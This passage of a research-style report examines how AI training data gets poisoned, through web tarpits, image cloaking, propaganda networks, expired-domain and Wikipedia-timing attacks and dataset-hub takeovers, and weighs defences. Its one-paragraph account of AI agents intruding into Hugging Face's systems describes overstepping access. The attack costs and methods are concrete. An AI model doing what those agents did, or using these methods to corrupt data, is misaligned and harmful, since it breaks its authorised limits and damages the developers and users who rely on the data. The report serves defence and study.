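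StarCoder2's filters for code also check form, which is why they passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's files, close to the 95.0% for real ones. Poison Fountain's code even refers to missing software packages less often than a published collection of real code does. Of the audited files that passed, 65.2% were defective, compared with 66.5% before filtering. But StarCoder2 collects its code from public repositories rather than web pages, so someone has to upload the faulty files first. At least one tool already automates the uploads. The 93.6% is therefore the chance that a file passes the filters once it has been uploaded, and the study doesn't estimate how often people upload such files.

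The study trained no models on this material, so its effect on them is unknown. It may be small, because Poison Fountain's errors vary, whereas a backdoor attack repeats the same pattern. Each defect that the human reviewers confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 collected documents. Such scattered errors resemble general data corruption, whose harm depends on the share of bad data, and a few hundred documents are a tiny share of a web corpus.

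The filters also missed more dangerous poison. Zhang and colleagues ran three published attacks, all with demonstrated effects on models, through the filters alongside clean versions of the same documents. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and some of the poisoned sets survived more often than the clean ones.

### Nightshade and the argument for sabotage

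Artists use a version of this tactic. Nightshade, released in January 2024, makes slight changes to an image before its owner posts it. People barely notice the changes, but a model trained on enough of these images produces the wrong content for a given prompt. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. Later research found that such protections weaken when model developers adapt their training or just enlarge the images before using them.

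Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, defends such tools as a response to an intrusion on the "moral rights of artists and users". He compares them with the make-up patterns artists devised to stop surveillance systems from recognising faces. An essay in Stuff (2026), a South African technology magazine, goes further, placing data poisoning in the tradition of civil disobedience alongside the Montgomery bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. Aaron's motive was more practical. He wrote Nepenthes because crawlers were overwhelming websites and he wanted them to respect robots.txt.

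TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that the harm may fall on the wrong people, because large AI companies filter their data heavily, while hospitals and banks often use systems trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. It adds that chatbots already repeat falsehoods, and that more false material makes this worse for all their users.

The CISPA measurements partly support this objection. FineWeb, the only training corpus known to contain a Nepenthes page, is a public dataset. The crawler that collected the page may not have ignored any instruction, because when the researchers checked the robots.txt file on Nepenthes' public site, it excluded only the download directories and left the maze open to crawlers. Poison Fountain's service answered even requests for robots.txt with generated content. These sites therefore trapped crawlers that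 obey robots.txt along with those that ignore it, which weakens the case for using them to enforce it.

Nightshade is easier to justify because artists poison only their own work, and a developer who asks permission can obtain a clean copy. It can still harm people who download a public image collection without knowing how its makers gathered it. Site owners can also block crawlers altogether, which is gentler because it withholds genuine data from developers without giving them false data. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers.

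Sabotage of training data is also less common than the publicity suggests. Zhang and colleagues classed 151 (4.6%) of 3,312 Reddit posts about concrete actions against AI as data poisoning, but they counted Nightshade separately, with other image-altering tools.

### The Pravda network

Governments and their allies may have stronger motives than protesters, and far more money. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a group of more than 190 websites, now known as the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), an account of building a multilingual model, summarises later investigations of the network. Investigators counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that the network's main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. They call this tactic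 "LLM grooming".

The number of articles is easier to establish than the aim, and neither shows that a model learned anything from the network. To enter a training corpus, an article has to pass through the same crawling, extraction and filtering as any other page. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may not have learned it from the network during training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and base the answer on the pages they retrieve, so a false page can influence an answer within hours of publication without having been in the training data.

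Hostile text that an AI system retrieves from the web is easily confused with text it learned in training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews describes this as poisoning a language model, but a search summary draws on current search results, so retrieval is the likelier explanation. A search company can correct a retrieved falsehood by dropping the page, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model to remove a learned one. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask the same question with web search switched off, and even then has to rule out other sources of the same claim.

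*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million articles from state-controlled media and measured how much of the web data used for language models comes from such outlets. The share was as high as 17.8% for Uyghur. In a separate experiment, the researchers had models answer questions about territorial disputes with state media as the retrieved material. The answers differed especially strongly between languages when that material came from outlets aimed at foreign audiences.

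Much of state media is ordinary news written for human readers, so it shouldn't be equated with poison. But the Uyghur figure shows how few publishers it can take to supply a large part of a small language's text. Graf and colleagues warn of the same weakness, because an attacker needs much less material to saturate a small language than to saturate English. If the share of poisoned text in the data affects whether a model learns planted beliefs, as seems likely, speakers of these languages are the most exposed.

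The TildeOpen team removed every domain under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered their Russian data by topic, on the grounds that Russian sources systematically suppress content that contradicts official narratives. Blocking the domains removes almost no useful text, but the topic filter may also remove honest Russian writing on the same subjects.

A list of domains also misses claims that have spread to other sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had people label whether search results supported Russian propaganda, then tested automatic methods against those labels. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the supporting documents because mainstream outlets also carried such content. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean it flagged every supporting document and nothing else. Smaller models often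 flagged pages that only discussed a propaganda claim, so a developer who used one as a filter would also discard journalism that exposes propaganda.

### Controls and what they cost

The most direct control on comments is to separate them from the rest of the page during text extraction. Graf and colleagues suggest either deleting comments or giving them separate filters. Deleting them would remove little from the corpus. Real comments passed the existing filters slightly more often than planted ones, at 7.2%, so about 0.18% of crawled pages currently contribute a comment (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072), and those pages would keep their articles. Forums are harder to protect because hostile text can enter through users' posts, which are also the only content worth keeping.

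A developer can also give less weight to whole pages that let anyone post without an account. Based on the two counts, this affects about 0.8% of crawled pages (23% of 3.4%). It is less precise than removing comments, because it also reduces the weight of the article above them. It also does nothing about attackers who register.

Weighting entire sites by their reputation or past quality takes even less computation. Ostendorff (2026) tested the limits of this approach in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, using about 3 million documents from 532,628 hosts (roughly, individual websites). Across ten automatic classifiers, differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest. A site's average score is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to its individual pages. Weighting by site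 discards good pages on weak sites and keeps bad pages on strong ones, and a commenter can choose to post on a strong site.

A site's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. In Ostendorff's simulations, a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages and started with the best-connected sites found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as one that chose sites at random. It also covered only about half as many top-level domains, the endings such as .fr or .org, so whole countries could lose representation. The quality scores come from the same sort of classifier that rated Poison Fountain's text above real web pages, so a site full of fluent errors could earn a good reputation.

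Limiting the number of pages taken from any one site keeps the damage from tarpits small, but loses the deeper pages of large legitimate sites. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers watch the communities where people announce these tools, since all three archived addresses came from public posts. Blocking a disclosed tarpit loses little legitimate data. But nobody had disclosed the two Iocaine sites with 4,353 documents, so developers can't rely on this control alone.

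Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as risky. This would work best on old articles, where a sudden batch of new comments is unusual. On active sites, most honest discussion is also new, so a strict rule would discard it or hold it back until a later crawl. Holding comments back would give moderators time to delete spam. The comparison can't help with a page that has been crawled only once.

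The same comparison could expose Poison Fountain, which returns different text at every visit, but it could also flag news sites' front pages, which change constantly. It would be less useful against Nepenthes, which keeps supplying new addresses. Deduplication would remove most copies from the blogger's tarpit, which reused a small pool of pages, but only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain.

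Site operators can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and moderating repetitive comments. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, 85% use WordPress, a publishing system, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them. About a fifth of those WordPress pages accepted comments without an account. Requiring accounts would exclude comments from people who don't bother to register. Model developers can't impose the change, and determined attackers can create accounts in bulk. None of these measures would stop an attacker who owns the site.

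Statistical poison detectors look for suspicious patterns in a dataset. For code and factual claims, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether the content is correct, but their tests suggest this approach isn't ready for use on whole corpora. They asked six language models to find the defects that human reviewers had found in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the reviewers scored 0.92 among themselves. A simpler program compared the names used in code with a list drawn from real software. It wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names as invented, so using it as a filter would reject most legitimate programs.

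## Can data change between the check and the download?

Curators check a page or picture on one day, but the people who train models on it may download it months or years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that depend on timing. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a web address after a dataset's makers have indexed it, so later users download something the makers never saw. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker changes a page, such as a Wikipedia article, shortly before a scheduled snapshot. The snapshot keeps the change even if an editor removes it from the live page soon afterwards.

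In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training set and studied the consequences. Carlini and colleagues asked whether a fairly unskilled attacker with little money could actually alter it when everyone who makes, hosts and downloads the dataset is honest.

### Why image datasets are lists of addresses

LAION-5B, published by the German non-profit LAION, pairs more than five billion image addresses with captions. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and redistributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION therefore publishes only the list, so the pictures at those addresses can change without any change to the list.

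The data at a web address can change after it is checked, partly because nobody owns a domain name permanently. The holder pays a registrar a regular fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can buy the name. The new holder can then serve any file at the old addresses. Criminals have long bought lapsed domains to exploit the trust attached to them, including domains that belonged to closed banks and to sites that supplied scripts to other websites.

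Someone who buys a domain in this way doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later request for those pictures goes to the buyer's server. But the captions are in the published list, so the buyer can't change them or add new entries.

An attacker could also break into a live site, tamper with an unencrypted download or take over abandoned cloud storage. Carlini and colleagues considered only expired domains, so a more capable attacker could reach more data than their figures indicate.

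### What expired domains cost

The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They counted it as buyable only if a registrar offered it directly, which excluded names held by resellers. To estimate what $1,000 would buy, they ranked the domains by the number of pictures per dollar.

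The table gives their results for seven of the datasets. CC-3M and Conceptual 12M contain captioned web pictures, and FaceScrub and PubFig contain photographs of celebrities. The shares for $1,000 are minimums, and the last column converts them into numbers of pictures.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | Share on expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
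| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |

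Older datasets have more expired domains, so an attacker can generally buy control of a larger share of their pictures. The same money buys control of far more pictures in the large recent datasets. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as the backdoor experiments on language models suggest, the large datasets are more exposed.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures.

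A dataset can be vulnerable on the day of its release. Researchers checked COYO-700M the day it came out and found that an attacker could already have gained control of 0.1% of it by buying domains for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains they collected first had since expired.

### Downloads within an attacker's reach

Someone who buys a domain can poison only downloads made after the purchase, so the danger depends on whether people still download these datasets. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset. They chose the three that had hosted the most pictures and three others at random. For a year from August 2022, their server recorded every request and answered image requests with an error message, so nobody received a substitute picture.

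The server received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers and other visitors. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of the address's requests to those domains also had to be for pictures in that dataset. Many of the addresses that met both conditions requested pictures in the same order as the published list. Because that order is random, the match is hard to explain unless they were downloading from the list.

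Over six months, more than 800 downloads met the conditions. CC-3M had at least 29 a month and LAION-400M at least 10. At that rate, a $60 purchase would reach at least 120 downloads of LAION-400M in a year. In a talk about *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini said that anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in the previous six months had trusted him not to poison them.

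The count probably misses some downloads, because a user who spread the work over several IP addresses or downloaded only part of a dataset could fail the 90% test. Partial downloads are common with the largest datasets. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, is a selection drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en.

### Whether the purchased pictures would be enough

Carlini and colleagues then tested the effect of an attack by altering their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a list of possible labels and chooses the closest.

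The researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available for purchase. They replaced all 1,000 with the same unrelated picture and left the captions alone. The domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000. After training, the model gave the unrelated picture the false label in 60% of cases.

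Another set of attacks targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses CLIP to block sexual and other unsuitable pictures. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures that LAION's list marked as unsafe with copies of the harmless one. The filter then wrongly flagged 90% of the harmless pictures according to the paper's appendix, or "above 90%" according to its main text.

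Each attack altered only 0.00025% of the dataset. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions and can instead choose domains whose pictures already have suitable ones. It is less useful for estimating how often such attacks succeed, because it consisted of one training run with ten targets of each kind. Each attack changed how the model treated only one picture, and none planted a trigger that would work on others.

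### The search for real attacks

Someone could have carried out such an attack years earlier, so the researchers looked for signs of one by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures.

For CC-3M, researchers had the original pictures and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. Only one domain had both changed hands and served pictures that looked different. It belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which detected any change to a file, flagged two more domains, but their owners had only let the registrations lapse and then renewed them, and the pictures had only been re-encoded.

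LAION-400M was harder to search because its makers had kept only a numerical summary of each picture. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures no longer closely matched their summaries, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one such picture. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the largest number of changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

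This is reasonable evidence that nobody had attacked these datasets on a large scale by then. It can't rule out a small attack, since the researchers examined only a sample of the LAION-400M domains. An attacker could also have altered pictures so slightly that their summaries still matched.

### Hashes and the pictures they discard

Carlini and colleagues propose that a dataset's makers prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each picture, which users check on download. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the same control. It works even if the attacker owns the domain, provided that the makers computed the hash before the attack.

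The difficulty is that websites often change picture files for innocent reasons, such as resizing or recompressing them. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC-3M with what the same addresses served in 2023:

| Pictures in CC-3M | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |

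A user who checked hashes in 2023 would therefore have lost 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still online. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600. For a researcher who considers an attack unlikely, that is a lot of data to lose to the check, and the loss grows as a dataset ages.

A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so a resized copy gets the same value as the original or a similar one. Checking downloads this way would discard far fewer pictures than using a cryptographic hash, which tolerates no change to the file. The COYO-700M dataset includes a perceptual hash for each picture. But tolerating resized copies also helps an attacker. Many different pictures produce similar values, and both the method and the value to match are public, so an attacker can make small adjustments to a poisoned picture until it matches.

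A user could instead check the registration records that the researchers searched and reject pictures from any domain that has changed hands since the list was made. This would keep most resized pictures and block attacks that rely on buying expired domains. It would also discard some legitimate sites, such as the two whose owners had renewed late, and it wouldn't detect an intruder on a site that had never changed hands. Nobody has measured how well this would work on a whole dataset.

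None of these checks protects against dishonest or compromised dataset makers who give different users different lists. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on the existing logs of websites' security certificates. Users could then confirm that they all had the same list.

### Who checks hashes now

Publishing hashes has little effect if download tools don't check them. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study but no official download tool. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could check the hashes, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

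After the researchers contacted the makers of all ten datasets, six datasets began to include hashes of the pictures: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared included no hashes.

The researchers also added a hash check to *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021), the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. As of October 2026, the check is still off by default. The instructions recommend it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warn that it discards some good pictures. By default, the tool records a hash of each file it downloads, but this reveals only changes made after the download.

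LAION computed the hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to the study, although it had assembled the dataset in the summer of 2022 (LAION, 2024). If someone replaced a picture in between, the hash matches the replacement, so the check will not detect the change.

LAION also describes the hashes as MD5 and SHA1, whereas Carlini and colleagues report the newer SHA-256. Even with the older functions, it is impractical to make a different file that has the same hash as somebody else's picture. But researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same MD5 or SHA1 hash. An attacker who already controlled an address when LAION computed the hashes could have supplied a harmless file and later replaced it with a poisoned one that had the same hash.

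LAION also used the hashes to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained such links, and LAION withdrew the dataset. It compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without having to open the pictures. LAION released the revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. On Hugging Face, a blocked copy of the original list carries a notice titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which directs users to the new version.

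LAION says the hashes ensure no unknown pictures can enter a training set built from Re-LAION-5B, but this is true only for users who turn on the check.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live site and instead offers scheduled snapshots, known as dumps, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to land just before the snapshot copies the page. An edit made at a random time would probably be gone before anyone copied the page for training, because Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly.

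At the time of the study, Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, began a dump of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the dump took nearly a day. The programs worked at almost the same speed each time, so an article they reached five hours into one dump would come up about five hours into the next. Wikimedia also published the starting time, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict to within about an hour when a program would copy a given article.

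They then measured how quickly editors undo changes. For ethical reasons, they made no edits themselves and instead searched 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history for comments indicating that someone had undone a change. Editors had undone about half of these changes within five minutes, but 35% lasted more than half an hour and 32% more than an hour.

An attempt fails if the edit comes after the program has copied the article, or if an editor removes it first. The expected success rate is therefore:

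share captured = average over all articles of [edit made in time] × [1 − P(editor undoes it before the copy)]

Here the first factor is 1 if the edit was in time and 0 if it was late. The researchers knew only the earliest and latest times each article could have been copied. They counted an edit as in time only if it came before the earliest time, and required it to survive until the latest time. With these conservative assumptions, 6.5% of edits would enter the dump.

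The estimate also assumes only one attempt per article, whereas a real attacker could repeat an edit after its removal. Other assumptions favor the attacker. The estimate ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on suspicious accounts, and the researchers used hindsight to choose how early to make the edits.

The 6.5% figure is best read as the chance that a single edit succeeds. To poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit nearly every article around the time of a single dump, which Carlini and colleagues say bans and limits would probably prevent. The estimate by Zhang, Rando and colleagues that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a corpus through Wikipedia depends on editing at the same unlikely scale. A smaller attack is more plausible. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need to edit about 3,850 articles to get 250 altered ones into a dump (250 ÷ 0.065).

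### Wikipedia in other languages

The same analysis for 35 other languages gave estimated success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so an attacker can predict more accurately when a program will reach each article.

Some of the low figures may be misleading. When an edition has few edits, its history shows only roughly when each article was copied, so the conservative method produces a very low estimate. Carlini and colleagues suspect this happened with Slovak and Slovenian. Their lists of words for recognising undone edits were also incomplete in every language.

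A successful edit may also have a larger effect on models for these languages, because they often depend more on Wikipedia. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, only on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Giving editors more time

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that give editors longer to find a bad edit before it enters a dump.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a program would reach a particular one. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit. If the dump takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance of being there at the right moment:

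share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% success rate without any defence because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, based on what the researchers could prove about the timing. An attacker who knew the exact moment of copying could make the edit seconds earlier and would nearly always succeed, unless the dump's order were random.

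About a tenth of undone edits lasted more than a day, which accounts for at least 2.4 hours of the 2.5-hour average (0.1 × 24). Random order therefore works against edits that editors notice quickly, but does little against those that last all day. Attackers could look for neglected articles, where edits are more likely to last, or use several accounts to restore an edit after its removal.

Alternatively, Wikimedia could take the snapshot and hold it for a day before release, applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the researchers' measurements, lengthening the review period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits undone from 50% to 90%, leaving one-fifth as much vandalism in the dump. This would delay the release by a day, and Wikimedia would have to decide whose corrections to accept. If it accepted them from anyone, an attacker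 could use the holding period to delete good material.

These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually undid. Neither defence helps with a plausible falsehood that no editor recognises.

### Wikimedia's new export system

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since replaced the dump system, apparently for other reasons. According to a public work ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new system will let Wikimedia guarantee a standard of service. By August 2026, Wikimedia's download page listed the new files first and described the old ones as deprecated.

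The new system produces its files from a central table of page revisions, so the 2022 timing measurements may no longer apply. Its exports still carry regular dates, such as 1 January 2026 for English Wikipedia, so an attacker can probably predict at least the day. Frontrunning becomes easier if every article is taken as it stood at one known moment, because the attacker no longer has to estimate a separate time for each, but harder if the files include corrections made after that moment. The 6.5% figure applies to the old system, which is going out of use, and the measurements would have to be repeated to get a figure for the new one.

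Developers can apply a holding period themselves, because the new exports include the full history of each page. For each article, they could use the latest revision that stood unchanged for at least a day. This requires processing much larger files and loses the most recent honest edits, but it doesn't depend on Wikimedia changing its procedure.

They can also obtain articles at times outsiders can't predict. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, supplies the current version of any single article on request. A free account allows 50,000 such requests a month, enough to recheck a selection of important articles but far too few to download the whole English edition.

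## What can go wrong on dataset hubs and with data sellers?

A finished dataset usually reaches model developers through a dataset hub or a seller. An attacker can easily publish poisoned data on a hub, but must then persuade people to use it. The alternative is to take over a dataset that people already use.

### How a hub works

Hugging Face, the most popular hub for open machine-learning projects, gives each user or organisation an account with a unique name. Each dataset has its own repository, a folder with a record of every change. The repository's address is the account name followed by the dataset name, as in "AIOrg/reviews". Repositories run on Git, a system for tracking versions of code. Git identifies each saved version, or revision, by a hash of the files and their history. Anyone with write permission can add a revision.

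Many users never look at a dataset's web page. They copy a line of code that names the dataset, and a loading library downloads it. Unless the code also specifies a revision, the library downloads the latest one. Programs that upload files authenticate with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password.

The hub also reads new datasets on its own servers, to show some of the rows as a preview and to convert many datasets to Parquet, a compact format for tables. A malicious dataset can therefore attack the hub as well as its users.

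### Leaked write tokens

Programmers sometimes publish code by mistake with a token still in it. In November 2023, Lasso Security searched public files on Hugging Face and GitHub for strings that looked like Hugging Face tokens. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that 1,681 of the tokens still worked and gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could write to an organisation's repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* describes the 655 users as organisations, which overstates the result.

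The tokens gave the team write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. To prove such access was real, the researchers created an empty model repository in the account where Meta publishes its Llama models. Lanyado reports no altered datasets. The researchers couldn't tell from their search whether anyone else had found the tokens earlier, although an owner could check a repository's history for unauthorized revisions.

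Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day they heard from Lasso. Hugging Face fixed a related fault that let an obsolete type of organisation token still read private files. Lanyado also criticised the hub for taking no action on exposed tokens, but according to Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023), Hugging Face already ran a tool that warned users about them. A warning leaves the token working until its owner acts, whereas GitHub revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository.

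### Names that change hands

When an account changes its name, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working. But anyone can then register the old name. If they create a repository with the same title as the original, the redirect breaks and the old code downloads their files. Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* calls this "AIJacking". It resembles buying an expired domain that other people still use.

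Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, distinguish two ways a stranger can take over an organisation's account name. If the organisation deletes its account, code that uses the name stops working, which gives users a chance to notice before a stranger takes the name. If the organisation first transfers its repositories to another account, the redirect hides the deletion and the code works throughout.

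Hugging Face has no public history of renamed accounts, so Legit Security collected old names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The company found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspects there were many more. It also took over "sberbank-ai", the former name of the "ai-forever" account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. It demonstrated the technique on models but says it also works for datasets.

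Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to models under names anyone could register. They also took over names listed in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues and ran their own code on the machines that loaded the models. They didn't count references to datasets, so the number of exposed datasets is unknown.

The Information reported that Hugging Face told Legit Security it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets. It had not retired "sberbank-ai", which it added to its list by hand after Legit Security's report. Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts no longer exist and stopped customers from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano nevertheless wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Hugging Face could remove most of it by permanently retiring every abandoned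 name. New users would have fewer names to choose from, which seems a minor drawback.

### Look-alike names

An attacker can also register a name that resembles a trusted one. *Organization confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who opened an unverified account in a company's name. Employees found it, mistook it for the official account and joined. Whoever controls such an account can publish datasets that appear to come from the company.

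This case involved one company, and nobody seems to have counted look-alike datasets. Verification marks on the hub's pages help people who visit them but do little for someone who copies a line of code from a tutorial, because the code contains only the name.

### Datasets that run code when loaded

Some publishers used to supply a Python script with their dataset to download the files and arrange them into rows. Loading the dataset ran the script with the user's permissions, so a malicious publisher could steal passwords or install software. Hugging Face first made users opt in through a setting called "trust_remote_code", which Legit Security advises people to keep off. Version 4.0 of its loading library, released in July 2025, dropped support for dataset scripts. Older versions can still run them.

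In July 2026, a group of AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers and then moved into some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI later said the agents were probably its own. Hugging Face says it has closed the routes they used.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models. The company goes further for its published software, which it says it verified as clean. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that later findings also showed no unauthorised changes, but cautions that they cover only what the company examined. A user who recorded a dataset's hashes before July 2026 can check independently whether it has changed since.

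### Harm to the downloader and harm to the model

Malicious code in a dataset harms the person who downloads it, usually as soon as the dataset loads, while poisoned data harms only a model that someone later trains on it. The two threats also need different defences, because a plain table of text contains no code to run but can still contain enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor.

Most documented attacks through hubs have relied on code. According to Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and others using the same weakness were still appearing a year later. The weakness was in pickle, a Python file format that can execute instructions when a program opens it.

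The closest thing to a public case of data poisoning is a personal blog post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026). The blogger claims to have uploaded 1,050 programming examples in October 2025, 50 of which contained a deliberate security flaw, with a description copied from a popular dataset. The poisoned dataset had 2,400 downloads by the following March. The blogger says Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of a report in April but had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it.

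Nobody can check this account, because the dataset's page is gone and the picture of it in the post is an AI-generated mock-up. The blogger also claims that the loading library runs scripts by default, which was no longer true by the time of the upload. The blogger trained no model on the data and doesn't know whether anyone else did. Automated programs also download datasets, so the 2,400 downloads could have come from far fewer people.

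The planted flaw made a function run a hidden command when the function's input contained a certain comment. The trigger would act on the finished program and not on the model, so the flaw was also not a backdoor in the usual sense. At most, a model would learn to write insecure code, and it is uncertain whether 50 examples could teach it that. About 50 were enough for the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the hidden tool calls in *SilentCall* needed at least 750.

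There is no confirmed public case of a poisoned hub dataset corrupting a model in use. This is only mildly reassuring, because such an attack would be hard to notice. Malware often contacts an outside server or matches a known pattern, while a poisoned example can look like any other row. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) lists Hugging Face's automatic checks on uploaded files, which cover malware, unsafe pickle files and leaked credentials. None of these checks would detect a wrong label or a biased sentence. Kaggle documents no malware or pickle scanning for the models its users upload.

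The first kind of harm can also lead to the second. An attacker whose code runs on a developer's computer may be able to edit the training data stored there, or steal a token and publish a new revision of the developer's datasets.

### What a buyer can check

Developers also pay for data. Marketplaces list datasets from many suppliers, brokers compile and resell data from various sources, and publishers license their archives. Smith and Ingram point out that collecting and labelling enough data is too expensive for most organisations, so they depend on public or commercial datasets. Researchers have studied attacks through sellers much less than attacks through hubs, and buyers have to judge the risk mainly from how the sales work.

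A buyer can confirm who the seller is and, if the seller supplies hashes or signatures, that the files arrived unchanged. The seller can also promise in the contract that the data came from a particular source and that it had the right to sell it. These promises may entitle the buyer to compensation, but they don't reveal poisoned records. A licence doesn't make the content trustworthy either. For example, Reddit, where anyone can post, has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI.

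A buyer of a newspaper's archive can check it by comparing a sample of articles with library copies. A broker's compilation can be harder to check because it may have no independent original, especially if the broker keeps the sources secret.

Buyers can also read a random sample. If a share r of the records is bad and the buyer reads m of them, the chance of seeing at least one bad record is approximately:

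P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)^m

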